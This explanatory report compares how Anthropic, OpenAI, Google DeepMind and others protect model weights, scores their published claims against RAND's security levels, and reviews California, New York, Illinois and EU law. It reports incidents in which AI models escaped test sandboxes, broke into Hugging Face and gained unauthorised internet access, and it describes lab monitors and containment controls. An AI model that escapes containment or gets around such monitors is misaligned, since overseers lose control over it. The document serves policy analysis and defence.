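Finally, some attackers are better than any team the lab can hire. Single-layer tests partly make up for this, because the testers do not need a zero-day to get past the other layers. They may still need one for the layer they are testing, and an OC4 group probably has it. The lab can ask its testers to proceed as if they had found one. In the test of the hardware cap, for example, it could give them control of the device's software and see whether the cable's physical limit still restricts the flow of data. If it does not,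 one unknown flaw in the device would defeat that layer.

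## What the labs have published about protecting their weights

Outside red teams report to the lab that hired them, not to the public, so customers, regulators and other labs have to rely on what a company chooses or is legally required to publish about its security. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a voluntary safety policy, a separate document written to satisfy new laws, and several accounts of how they responded to the incidents of 2026. Only a small part of this material covers weight security, and some of the terms look like RAND's but have different meanings.

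### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from AI, in September 2023. In the early versions, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 covers both misuse of a model and theft of its weights. It is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name.

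Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Its report from that time describes the security half of ASL-3 as protection against non-state attackers. The measures include more than 100 controls, which Anthropic says cover an attack from the first break-in, through movement between systems, to the removal of the data. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and changes to important systems go through a stricter process. The measures also include the limits on outgoing data.

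That month Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers that the standard has to stop. In the policy's record of changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. Before 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered, for example, an engineer who carefully plans a theft for personal gain, or an employee whom a foreign government blackmails into a clumsy theft.

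The most detailed public list of Anthropic's security controls dates from October 2024, when the company described its plans for ASL-3. It called the descriptions non-binding and said that many of the controls were already in place. They include:

| Area | What Anthropic planned |
|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Nobody keeps lasting, high-level access. Staff get temporary permission after giving a reason, confirming with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. |
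| Research tools | Researchers use tools that do not give them direct access to the weights. |
| Staff computers | A computer that falls behind on critical updates loses access until it has them. |
| Outside software | Automatic scans check every incoming package, and each package needs a record of where it came from. |
| Cloud systems | Anthropic audits its settings regularly, and the security team reviews changes to infrastructure. |
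| Detection | Central logs feed automatic alerts, and decoys include fake model weights. |
| Buildings | Specialists sweep the premises for hidden devices and intruders. |
| Testing | Outside teams simulate dishonest employees and attacks through software suppliers. |

Several of these measures also appear on RAND's SL3 list, including the decoys, the sweeps and the end of persistent access. Anthropic's list does not mention RAND or use the term "zero trust", but its rules for temporary, minimal access fit the idea.

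The same page describes a "defense-in-depth architecture" with four main layers, which a reader could mistake for the four independent layers that RAND requires at SL4. Anthropic's four layers protect against misuse of a running model:

- rules about which customers get which safeguards
- filters that check questions and answers as they pass
- slower monitoring that looks for threats afterwards
- detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules

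None of them would stop a thief from copying the weights.

Anthropic also published its list of plans later than it had first indicated. In its 2023 policy, it promised that once RAND's report was out, it would provide a more comprehensive list of the ASL-3 security measures it had implemented. RAND published the report in May 2024, and Anthropic published the plans in October. The 2023 policy also had a wider aim, called containment, which covered the risk that a model might copy its own weights out of the company, at least at the levels above ASL-3. The October 2024 version dealt only with security against theft.

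### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to have ASL-3 safeguards in place before it could deploy or store a model that had passed the relevant capability threshold. A separate rule covered cases where the company could not put those safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced this structure with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates two things. One is a set of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. The other is a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

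- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and given priority to competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone.

Anthropic illustrates the third reason with weight security. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic adds that it could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

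There is a good case for dropping a promise that no company can keep, since it protects nobody and tempts the company to interpret it generously. But RAND's remark applies only to its top security level. A lab working alone might still be able to commit to SL4 and keep binding rules for the levels it can reach. The difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold is a separate problem, which Anthropic had handled cautiously by applying the safeguards when it was unsure.

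Anthropic now sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Two of the first goals directly concern security. One was to start "moonshot" research projects on unusual ways to reach a level of information security that nobody has achieved. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The other goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

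Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the roadmap's goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October 2026. The goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses. The targets were the filters against chemical and biological weapons. A team could meet this goal without trying to reach the servers that store the weights.

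The new policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months in redacted form. Each report is meant to explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the current safeguards fit together, and to describe any gap between those safeguards and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review an unredacted or almost unredacted copy. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require such a review but that it was running pilots.

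Version 3.2, from April, gave more power over these reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee Anthropic on behalf of the public. The trust may now request a review, and it approves the reviewers. The reviewers examine the company's reasoning and decisions, whereas the tests RAND wants at SL3 have outsiders attack the systems themselves.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers weight security in its chapter on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The section is less than a page long and appears alongside sections on sandboxes and code review. An earlier Anthropic report listed weight security among the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The change restores part of the wider aim of 2023, because Anthropic again treats its own models as a possible threat that weight security must protect against.

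Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite. The latest version listed is 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Two of the revisions clarified or adjusted the capability thresholds. Version 3.1 also states explicitly that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay to its latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company will use the time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Johnson describes a delay to the model's release, whereas *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated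 Press, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to its training. The difference matters for security because a lab that delays only the release already has a finished set of weights to protect.

### OpenAI's policies

OpenAI described the security of its research systems in 2024 in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, which Swipe Insight summarises in *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*. A service called AccessManager gave people only the permissions they needed, and GPT-4 helped assign suitable roles. Access to sensitive resources required approval from several people, as did merging code into the version that OpenAI deploys. OpenAI described its protection of the weights as defence in depth.

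OpenAI had also proposed six measures for protecting advanced AI in general. According to The Decoder, one was to keep weights encrypted until they are loaded onto a GPU, and to let only authorised GPUs decrypt them. Another was to isolate networks so that AI systems could work offline. These were proposals for how security should develop, not a description of what OpenAI already had.

OpenAI's main safety policy is the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under version 2, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee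 oversees the decisions.

More about weight security appears in a second document, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups the main measures under four headings:

| Heading | Measures |
|---|---|
| Unreleased model weights | Encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multifactor login, approval by several people, detailed logs, and physical controls and inspections where the machines are |
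| Interfaces to unreleased weights | Access for authorised staff only, with regular reviews, rate limits and monitoring |
| Insider threats | Screening and training of employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing data by default |
| Security assurance | Internal and external assessments, including red teams, penetration tests, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification |

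OpenAI does not name a RAND level or mention zero trust in this document. It describes "layered controls" without saying how many there are or how far each depends on the others. Insiders are the only attackers it names in connection with security, so a reader cannot tell whether the measures are meant to stop a criminal group or a state. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not exclude any attackers from its scope. It publishes no figures for the rate limits.

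OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so the company may use measures that are not on it. For example, the document mentions encryption only for stored weights and weights in transit, but OpenAI may also use confidential computing, which its 2024 proposals favoured.

Two of the items involve independent auditors. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its information security, and a certificate means an accredited body has checked the organisation's management system against it. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm checks whether the controls a company has described worked as described over a period of months. The auditors can confirm that a rule about access approvals exists and that staff follow it. Neither scheme requires them to estimate how much money or time an attacker would need to steal the weights.

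### OpenAI's new containment measures

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to publish much more about the environments where it trains and tests them. The measures it describes are mainly meant to contain models, but they also affect weight security, because a model that takes over a research server is in the same position as a human intruder who has done so.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
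|---|---|
| 18 August | A two-week pause in some training, with stronger isolation and monitoring for research |
| 1 September | Its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. |
| 28 September | First guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe |
| 23 October | Frontier training and testing without internet access |
| 18 November | A description of its safeguards from research to public release |

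The August measures come closest to RAND's idea of independent layers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one program, or one service that supports it, is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. These controls address the weakness in the old sandbox, where control of the package service gave immediate access to the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced persistent access.

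OpenAI states this as an aim of the design, whereas RAND also wants testers to check each layer separately. The aim covers only the routes from a research program to the internet or to other internal networks, so it does not cover an employee who carries weights out on a portable drive.

OpenAI applied the strictest version to Astra and to other work involving hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that it did so because the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. In August, some of its training and testing was still paused until OpenAI could move the work to the new environments. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was also on hold.

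The new monitoring starts with detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

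These times show why monitoring cannot replace a limit on outgoing data. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry about 450 GB in an hour. That is almost half of the imaginary lab's weights file, or all of it if the thief compresses the weights first.

In the autumn, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power were still an aspiration.

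From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that, following a decision in October, the company now trains its frontier models offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The attacks included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for models working on separate tasks to communicate. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences.

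OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped these measures in November under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". Here the phrase means successive safeguards on a model's behaviour in research, in use by employees and after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI said the July incident showed that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models, and it did not claim that the new ones were unbreakable.

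If a research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, which is much faster than the procedure from August. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops. An attacker therefore can't keep that output going by disabling Control Room, but a fault in it can halt research.

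The offline rule ends when a model leaves research. After tests of the model's behaviour and its monitors, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Its access to the weights then depends on the permissions that OpenAI gives to staff and their agents. OpenAI also has outside parties test its most capable models and the protections against misuse. These tests cover what the models do, so they are not an outside check on how well OpenAI guards the weights.

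### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind has tied its policy to RAND's scale more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, and version 2, from February 2025, recommends a RAND security level for each. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers.

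Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that it was referring to the principles behind RAND's levels, not to the benchmarks. A recommendation of SL3 in this framework is therefore about the kind of attacker to stop and does not by itself commit Google to two independent layers or to CISA's Advanced stage.

Four other companies published frameworks in 2025 that deal with weight security more briefly:

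| Company and document | What it said about protecting weights |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) | High-risk models get protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Critical-risk models will probably also need physical limits on bandwidth. |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) | Training and use take place on Amazon's own Nitro hardware, which isolates customers' work from the company's operators. |
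| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | For models with critical risks, only a small number of experts get access, and Meta prevents theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Security should be sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. |

Microsoft's wording for high-risk models is close to RAND's description of SL3, which also covers both criminal groups and insiders. Meta's policy has a different starting point because the company has deliberately released the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download them without having to steal them.

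### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three state laws on the largest AI developers. It requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard of security, so a developer can satisfy this requirement with a few general sentences if they are true and it acts on them. It may also leave out details to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it explains in general terms what it left out and why.

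The restriction to unreleased weights explains the wording of OpenAI's document. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has not made the weights available for download, so it would include the weights behind a public chatbot.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A lab whose weights were stolen might therefore have no duty under this definition to tell the state until someone was killed or injured as a result.

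New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The usefulness of these audits for weight security will depend on the standard the auditors apply. If they check only whether a lab follows its own framework, a lab with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with exact promises.

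The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must state which attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. An appendix lists security objectives and measures, such as a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

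OpenAI's four headings follow this appendix almost word for word, which suggests that OpenAI organised its document around the regulator's questions. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the European code, so the Commission may see details of OpenAI's security that the public does not, including which attackers the company plans for.

The code is also stricter than California's law about theft. It requires an initial report to the regulator within five days when a serious security breach involves the copying of model weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The same deadline applies when a model copies out its own weights. The report goes to the regulator, so the public might still not hear of the incident. The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

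Court cases may reveal more information. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped from test environments. California wants a court order requiring safeguards.

### Anthropic and OpenAI side by side

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026); *Risk Report* (August 2026); ASL-3 report (May 2025) | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2; *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026); *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) |
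| Attackers it aims to stop | Sophisticated non-state attackers, under ASL-3 | Insiders; the governance framework names no other type |
| Attackers it excludes | Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, under version 2.2 of the policy (May 2025) | None stated in the governance framework |
| Access to the weights | Authorisation by two people; temporary access in the 2024 plans | Approval by several people, multifactor login and logs |
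| Limits on outgoing data | "Preliminary" bandwidth limits | Rate-limited interfaces and restricted outgoing data, without figures |
| RAND's levels | Cites SL5 as not currently possible | None in the governance framework |
| Layers | More than 100 controls | "Layered controls", without a number; since August 2026, research networks designed to withstand any single break-in |
| Zero trust | Not named in the 2024 plans, which include temporary, minimal access | Not named in the governance framework |
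| Outside checks | Expert review of Risk Reports in some circumstances; outside red teams in the 2024 plans | ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 Type II audits and external assessments |
| Main change in 2026 | Replaced conditional commitments with its own plans, public goals and recommendations for the industry | Moved frontier training offline and extended monitoring |

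## Scoring a lab's published claims against the benchmarks

Anthropic and OpenAI do not place themselves at any of RAND's levels in their main security documents, so a customer or regulator who wants to know which level a lab meets has to compare its claims with RAND's list, one measure at a time. This is less reliable than testing the lab's systems by attacking them, but anyone can do it, and it shows which measures the lab's published claims don't address.

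### A procedure in six steps

RAND gives no method for scoring a lab from the outside. These steps are one way to do it:

1. Split the lab's statement into single claims. "Hardware keys and two-person approval protect the weights" is two claims.
2. Mark each claim as planned, in place, tested, or checked by outsiders.
3. Match each claim to a measure on RAND's list and decide whether it meets the measure fully, partly or not at all.
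4. If the lab has not mentioned a measure, mark it as unknown.
5. Sort the results by path to the weights, and let the weakest path set the grade.
6. Report a range. Its bottom is the highest level at which the lab's claims cover every measure, and its top is the highest level that the published evidence does not rule out.

Labs often list planned controls beside finished ones. Anthropic's October 2024 list does not show which of its controls were already in place, so a scorer has to mark all of them as planned.

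A measure that a lab doesn't mention is best scored as unknown, because the lab may lack it or may be keeping quiet to avoid helping an attacker. Treating silence as a failure would penalise secure labs for being discreet, and giving credit for it would encourage labs to publish nothing. Each unknown widens the range of possible scores, and the lab can narrow that range by answering more questions.

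### Anthropic's statement against ten measures

Of the three main labs, Anthropic has published the most detailed statement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025). The scores below describe that month. Anthropic has since promised to maintain or improve these protections, and the research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lists this among the things Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors.

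| SL3 measure | What Anthropic published | Status | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers, each tested alone | More than 100 new controls, with no count of layers | In place | Unknown |
| Zero trust at CISA's Advanced stage | Hardware keys, device checks, divided networks and access that depends on context, but no stage | In place | Unknown |
| Interfaces that stop even authorised users reading the file | Research tools without direct access to the weights (2024 list) | Planned | Unknown |
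| At most 100, 50 and 20 people with the three kinds of access | No figures | None | Unknown |
| No persistent access | Permission expires automatically. | In place | Probably met |
| Two people approve every change to sensitive code, with no way around the rule | Additional reviews on "some changes" | In place | Partly met |
| Machines not shared with other organisations | Cloud partners must provide "logical separation". | Required of partners | Unknown |
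| An elite, well-funded outside red team with the code and staff logins | Regular attacks by outside testers, without the conditions | In place | Partly met |
| A security team of at least 24 people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger | 5.2 per cent of staff in security and "security-adjacent" roles | In place | Probably met |
| Decoys that raise an alarm | Honeypots | In place | Met |

Half of the verdicts are "unknown", including those on the three measures that most shape the architecture. No control has the status "tested" or "checked by outsiders". Anthropic reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its first ASL-3 design and that it holds several security certifications, but it does not publish results for individual controls.

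Anthropic comes closest to describing an independent layer, as RAND defines it, when it discusses its limits on outgoing data. It expects the limits to become low enough that even someone who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. But Anthropic was describing what it hoped the limits would become, and it called the existing ones preliminary.

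Code changes score "partly met" for two reasons. Anthropic required extra reviews only for some changes, and used Claude to help review routine ones. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work, whereas RAND calls for a rule that nobody can bypass.

Two of the verdicts are qualified with "probably". Access to the weights expires, but Anthropic's policy also mentions insiders with "persistent access" to systems that process the weights, so some people may have kept their access. The staffing figure includes adjacent roles, and if more than one in 26 of the people counted worked in such a role, the security team itself would be below 5 per cent.

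The next step is to sort this evidence by path:

- **Outside criminals:** Anthropic says it aims to stop them and describes many relevant controls, but not whether any two are independent.
- **Employees who can request access to the weights:** Anthropic does not promise to stop them. They would still need a colleague's approval.
- **Staff of the cloud companies:** Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, but does not say how it checks them or whether it has machines to itself.

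The evidence on each path is compatible with SL2 or SL3, so the overall score is SL2 to SL3. The lower end assumes that Anthropic meets all of SL1 and SL2, which a full score would have to check in the same way. Anthropic is very unlikely to have met SL4 in May 2025, because its limits on outgoing data were preliminary and it was not trying to stop state-backed attackers.

This score describes the security Anthropic may have had, which could be better than what it promised. Its promise fell short of SL3 because it did not cover threats from employees with access to the weights. A critic quoted in Habryka's 2025 post on Anthropic's security points out that this exclusion also weakens the promise about outsiders, since criminals typically break in by taking over an employee's account. Requiring a second person's approval reduces that risk, provided the criminals cannot take over two accounts.

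Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mentions RAND's SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, not as a description of Anthropic's own security. The policy says security roughly in line with SL4 would probably be necessary for models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, or that could greatly speed up AI research. For models that help people with basic training make known weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is closer to SL2.

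### Wording that settles a measure

Many claims leave a measure unknown because they would be true of both a well-protected lab and a badly protected one. The imaginary lab could write any of the sentences in the first column below without lying. Those in the last column would let a scorer reach a verdict:

| Vague claim | What it leaves open | Claim that settles the measure |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiple layers of security protect our weights." | All the layers may depend on one sign-on system. | "Every path to every copy passes through two layers with separate logins, administrators and software updates. In September, outside testers attacked each layer as if the other had failed. Both held." |
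| "We follow zero trust principles." | A lab at CISA's Initial stage could say the same. | "In June, an outside assessor graded the whole company on version 2.0 of CISA's model. All 22 functions were at Advanced or above." |
| "Only staff who need the weights have access." | Twenty people may need access, or two thousand. | "Twelve people can start a copy and 40 can run code on the weights with capped output. Nobody can read the file. These figures include administrators and cloud staff." |
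| "Leading experts regularly test our security." | The experts may have had a week and no inside information. | "Six testers spent ten weeks trying to steal the weights. They had our source code, two employees' logins and a budget of $1 million." |

OpenAI's "layered controls" and Anthropic's "more than 100 controls" both have the weakness in the first row.

The specific claims do not name a product, a building or a person, so they would give an attacker little help. They are also riskier for the lab to make. If a lab states how many people can copy the weights, a higher count would show that the claim was false, whereas a claim that "only staff who need the weights" can copy them is hard to disprove.

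### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 would be marked unknown on more measures than Anthropic's report. It mentions outside tests and approval by several people, which would partly meet two of the ten measures. It gives no numbers for access or staffing and no zero trust stage. Decoys would count as planned, since OpenAI has said it will add tripwires.

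OpenAI has a stronger claim to independent layers in the research and training networks it redesigned in 2026. A scorer should grade the training systems separately from the servers that answer customers, because OpenAI has said much less about how it protects the weights on those servers. The customer servers could be the weakest path, in which case they would set the overall grade.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND levels, which count as "planned" in the second step of the procedure and leave the status of almost all ten measures unknown. Google has one structural advantage because it owns large data centres and depends less on another company's staff.

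### What independent ratings measure

Two organisations publish ratings that people sometimes quote as evidence of a lab's security. A panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got C+, the highest grade awarded, and Google DeepMind got C. The non-profit SaferAI rated companies' risk management in July 2025, mainly from their published frameworks. It gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

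Both headline scores combine security with many other subjects, such as governance and the testing of dangerous capabilities, so a lab could raise its score by publishing a better policy without making its weights harder to steal. The ratings are useful for comparing how openly and systematically companies manage risk, but a grade such as C+ does not correspond to a particular RAND security level.

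The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. This is one reader's opinion of Anthropic's 186-page August report, which has less than a page on weight security. Anthropic's February 2026 report had about two pages on the subject, so outsiders had less to judge by in August.

### How far the experts agree on the levels

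A score also depends on how good the benchmark is. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection overall, some slightly less, and others would have added or removed a few measures. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were deeper and concerned what it takes to stop a state at all. The most controversial measures were those that would seriously harm a lab's productivity, collaboration and culture.

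A missing measure is the strongest evidence against a lab's claim at SL2, where most experts thought the measure belonged on the list. At SL3, one missing measure may reflect a reasonable difference of opinion. At SL4 and SL5, a scorer should publish the verdict on each measure as well as the lab's overall level, because a reader may not accept RAND's list.

The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones contribute most to security, so the procedure does not add up points. A lab that met nine of the ten measures above would score 90 per cent even if the missing measure were the most important one for preventing theft.

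### When the weights sit on another company's machines

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three also develop AI models of their own. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there that this arrangement probably breaks Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has four steps:

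1. The ASL-3 standard promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no stated exception for those of Anthropic's partners.
2. Claude is available in many of the partners' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a partner could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access, for example by changing the entry logs or sending a new copy of the model to a different machine.
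4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.

If all four are true, Anthropic was breaking its promise even if no partner ever tried to steal anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere the company deploys its models, including the cloud. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy did not cover this attack because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. Both replies can be true, since Anthropic could apply the same controls everywhere without expecting them to stop a partner's own executives.

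Much of the discussion then concerned the meaning of "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors, and estimated that a definition broad enough to include the partners' staff would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise. Others he had asked expected the number to be 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought an insider could be anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited CISA's definition in support. He also thought most such people worked at Anthropic.

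But the policy's definition covers access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky said he did not know why Anthropic chose that wording. Habryka answered that if only people with authorised access count as insiders, an executive who can reach the machines without authorisation is not excluded, so the original objection stands. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he was not personally confident.

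This argument about words makes no difference to a claim to SL3, because RAND's definition of SL3 covers both disgruntled employees and industrial espionage. A cloud company's spy is in scope under either name. RAND also says that any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must have security to match the lab's own. Its example of a suitable cloud service is Amazon's separate GovCloud rather than its standard service. If Habryka is right that Claude runs in ordinary data centres, Anthropic would need equivalent protection to reach SL3 on this path.

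The two sides also disagreed about whether such a theft is realistic. Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, said that it would be a felony and that the damage to Microsoft from getting caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies has a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

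Habryka also gave a hypothetical calculation in which 30 per cent of a company's value depends on having the best model, and stealing a rival's weights makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The theft is then worth 3 per cent of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the theft is worthwhile only if getting caught would cost the company less than 30 per cent of its value. Prison sentences for the executives could easily outweigh the gain, though Habryka pointed out that similar penalties did not prevent Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

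One commenter defended the cloud companies by pointing out that Amazon's Nitro hardware gives its staff no administrator account from which they could read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. This is a good answer to the worry about a curious or bribed administrator. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it, and that Anthropic's own guide to confidential computing recommends protections that most data centres lack. The cheap memory attacks on Intel and AMD servers support the general point about physical access, although the researchers did not test Nitro.

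A lab that uses enclaves and keeps the keys itself can therefore reasonably promise protection from a host's ordinary administrators, but not from the host's leadership while the host controls the building, guards and repairs. A lab that accepts this risk should say so. Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for large computing providers, choose a word other than "insider", or at least define the term. Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification in the next version.

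In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic instead considers who could cause a catastrophe with the stolen weights. For the least dangerous class of models it covers, these are individuals and fairly small teams, so theft by Microsoft would matter little. For the most dangerous class, Anthropic recommends protection against the strongest plausible attackers, except that companies under a credible safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This is a defensible way to set priorities for public safety, but it is less useful to an investor who worries about a competitor taking the model.

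### Secrecy and who could check

At SL4, RAND tells labs to treat information about significant parts of their weight security as sensitive. Staff should store documents about it securely and discuss the system only in secure places. Most employees should not be able to see some of the monitoring systems. A lab that follows this advice publishes less as its security improves, so to outsiders an SL4 lab may look much like one with no protections to describe.

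Secrecy is not meant to replace protection, and the outside red teams that RAND requires still have to know the details. The difficulty is choosing red teams that both the lab and the public can trust, and agreeing on what they may publish.

Outside auditors could check a lab against RAND's list and publish whether it meets each measure without revealing how. The security certificates labs hold now do not do this. Such an audit would resolve many of the unknowns in Anthropic's score, and the audits Illinois will require could take this form. However, the lab usually chooses and pays the auditor, and few audit firms employ people who can simulate attacks by state hackers.

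Government evaluators know more about such attackers and can handle secrets. But a government may keep its findings secret, which would leave customers and the public no better informed. Foreign customers may also regard that government as one of the attackers. An office that holds the plans of every lab's defences would itself be an attractive target.

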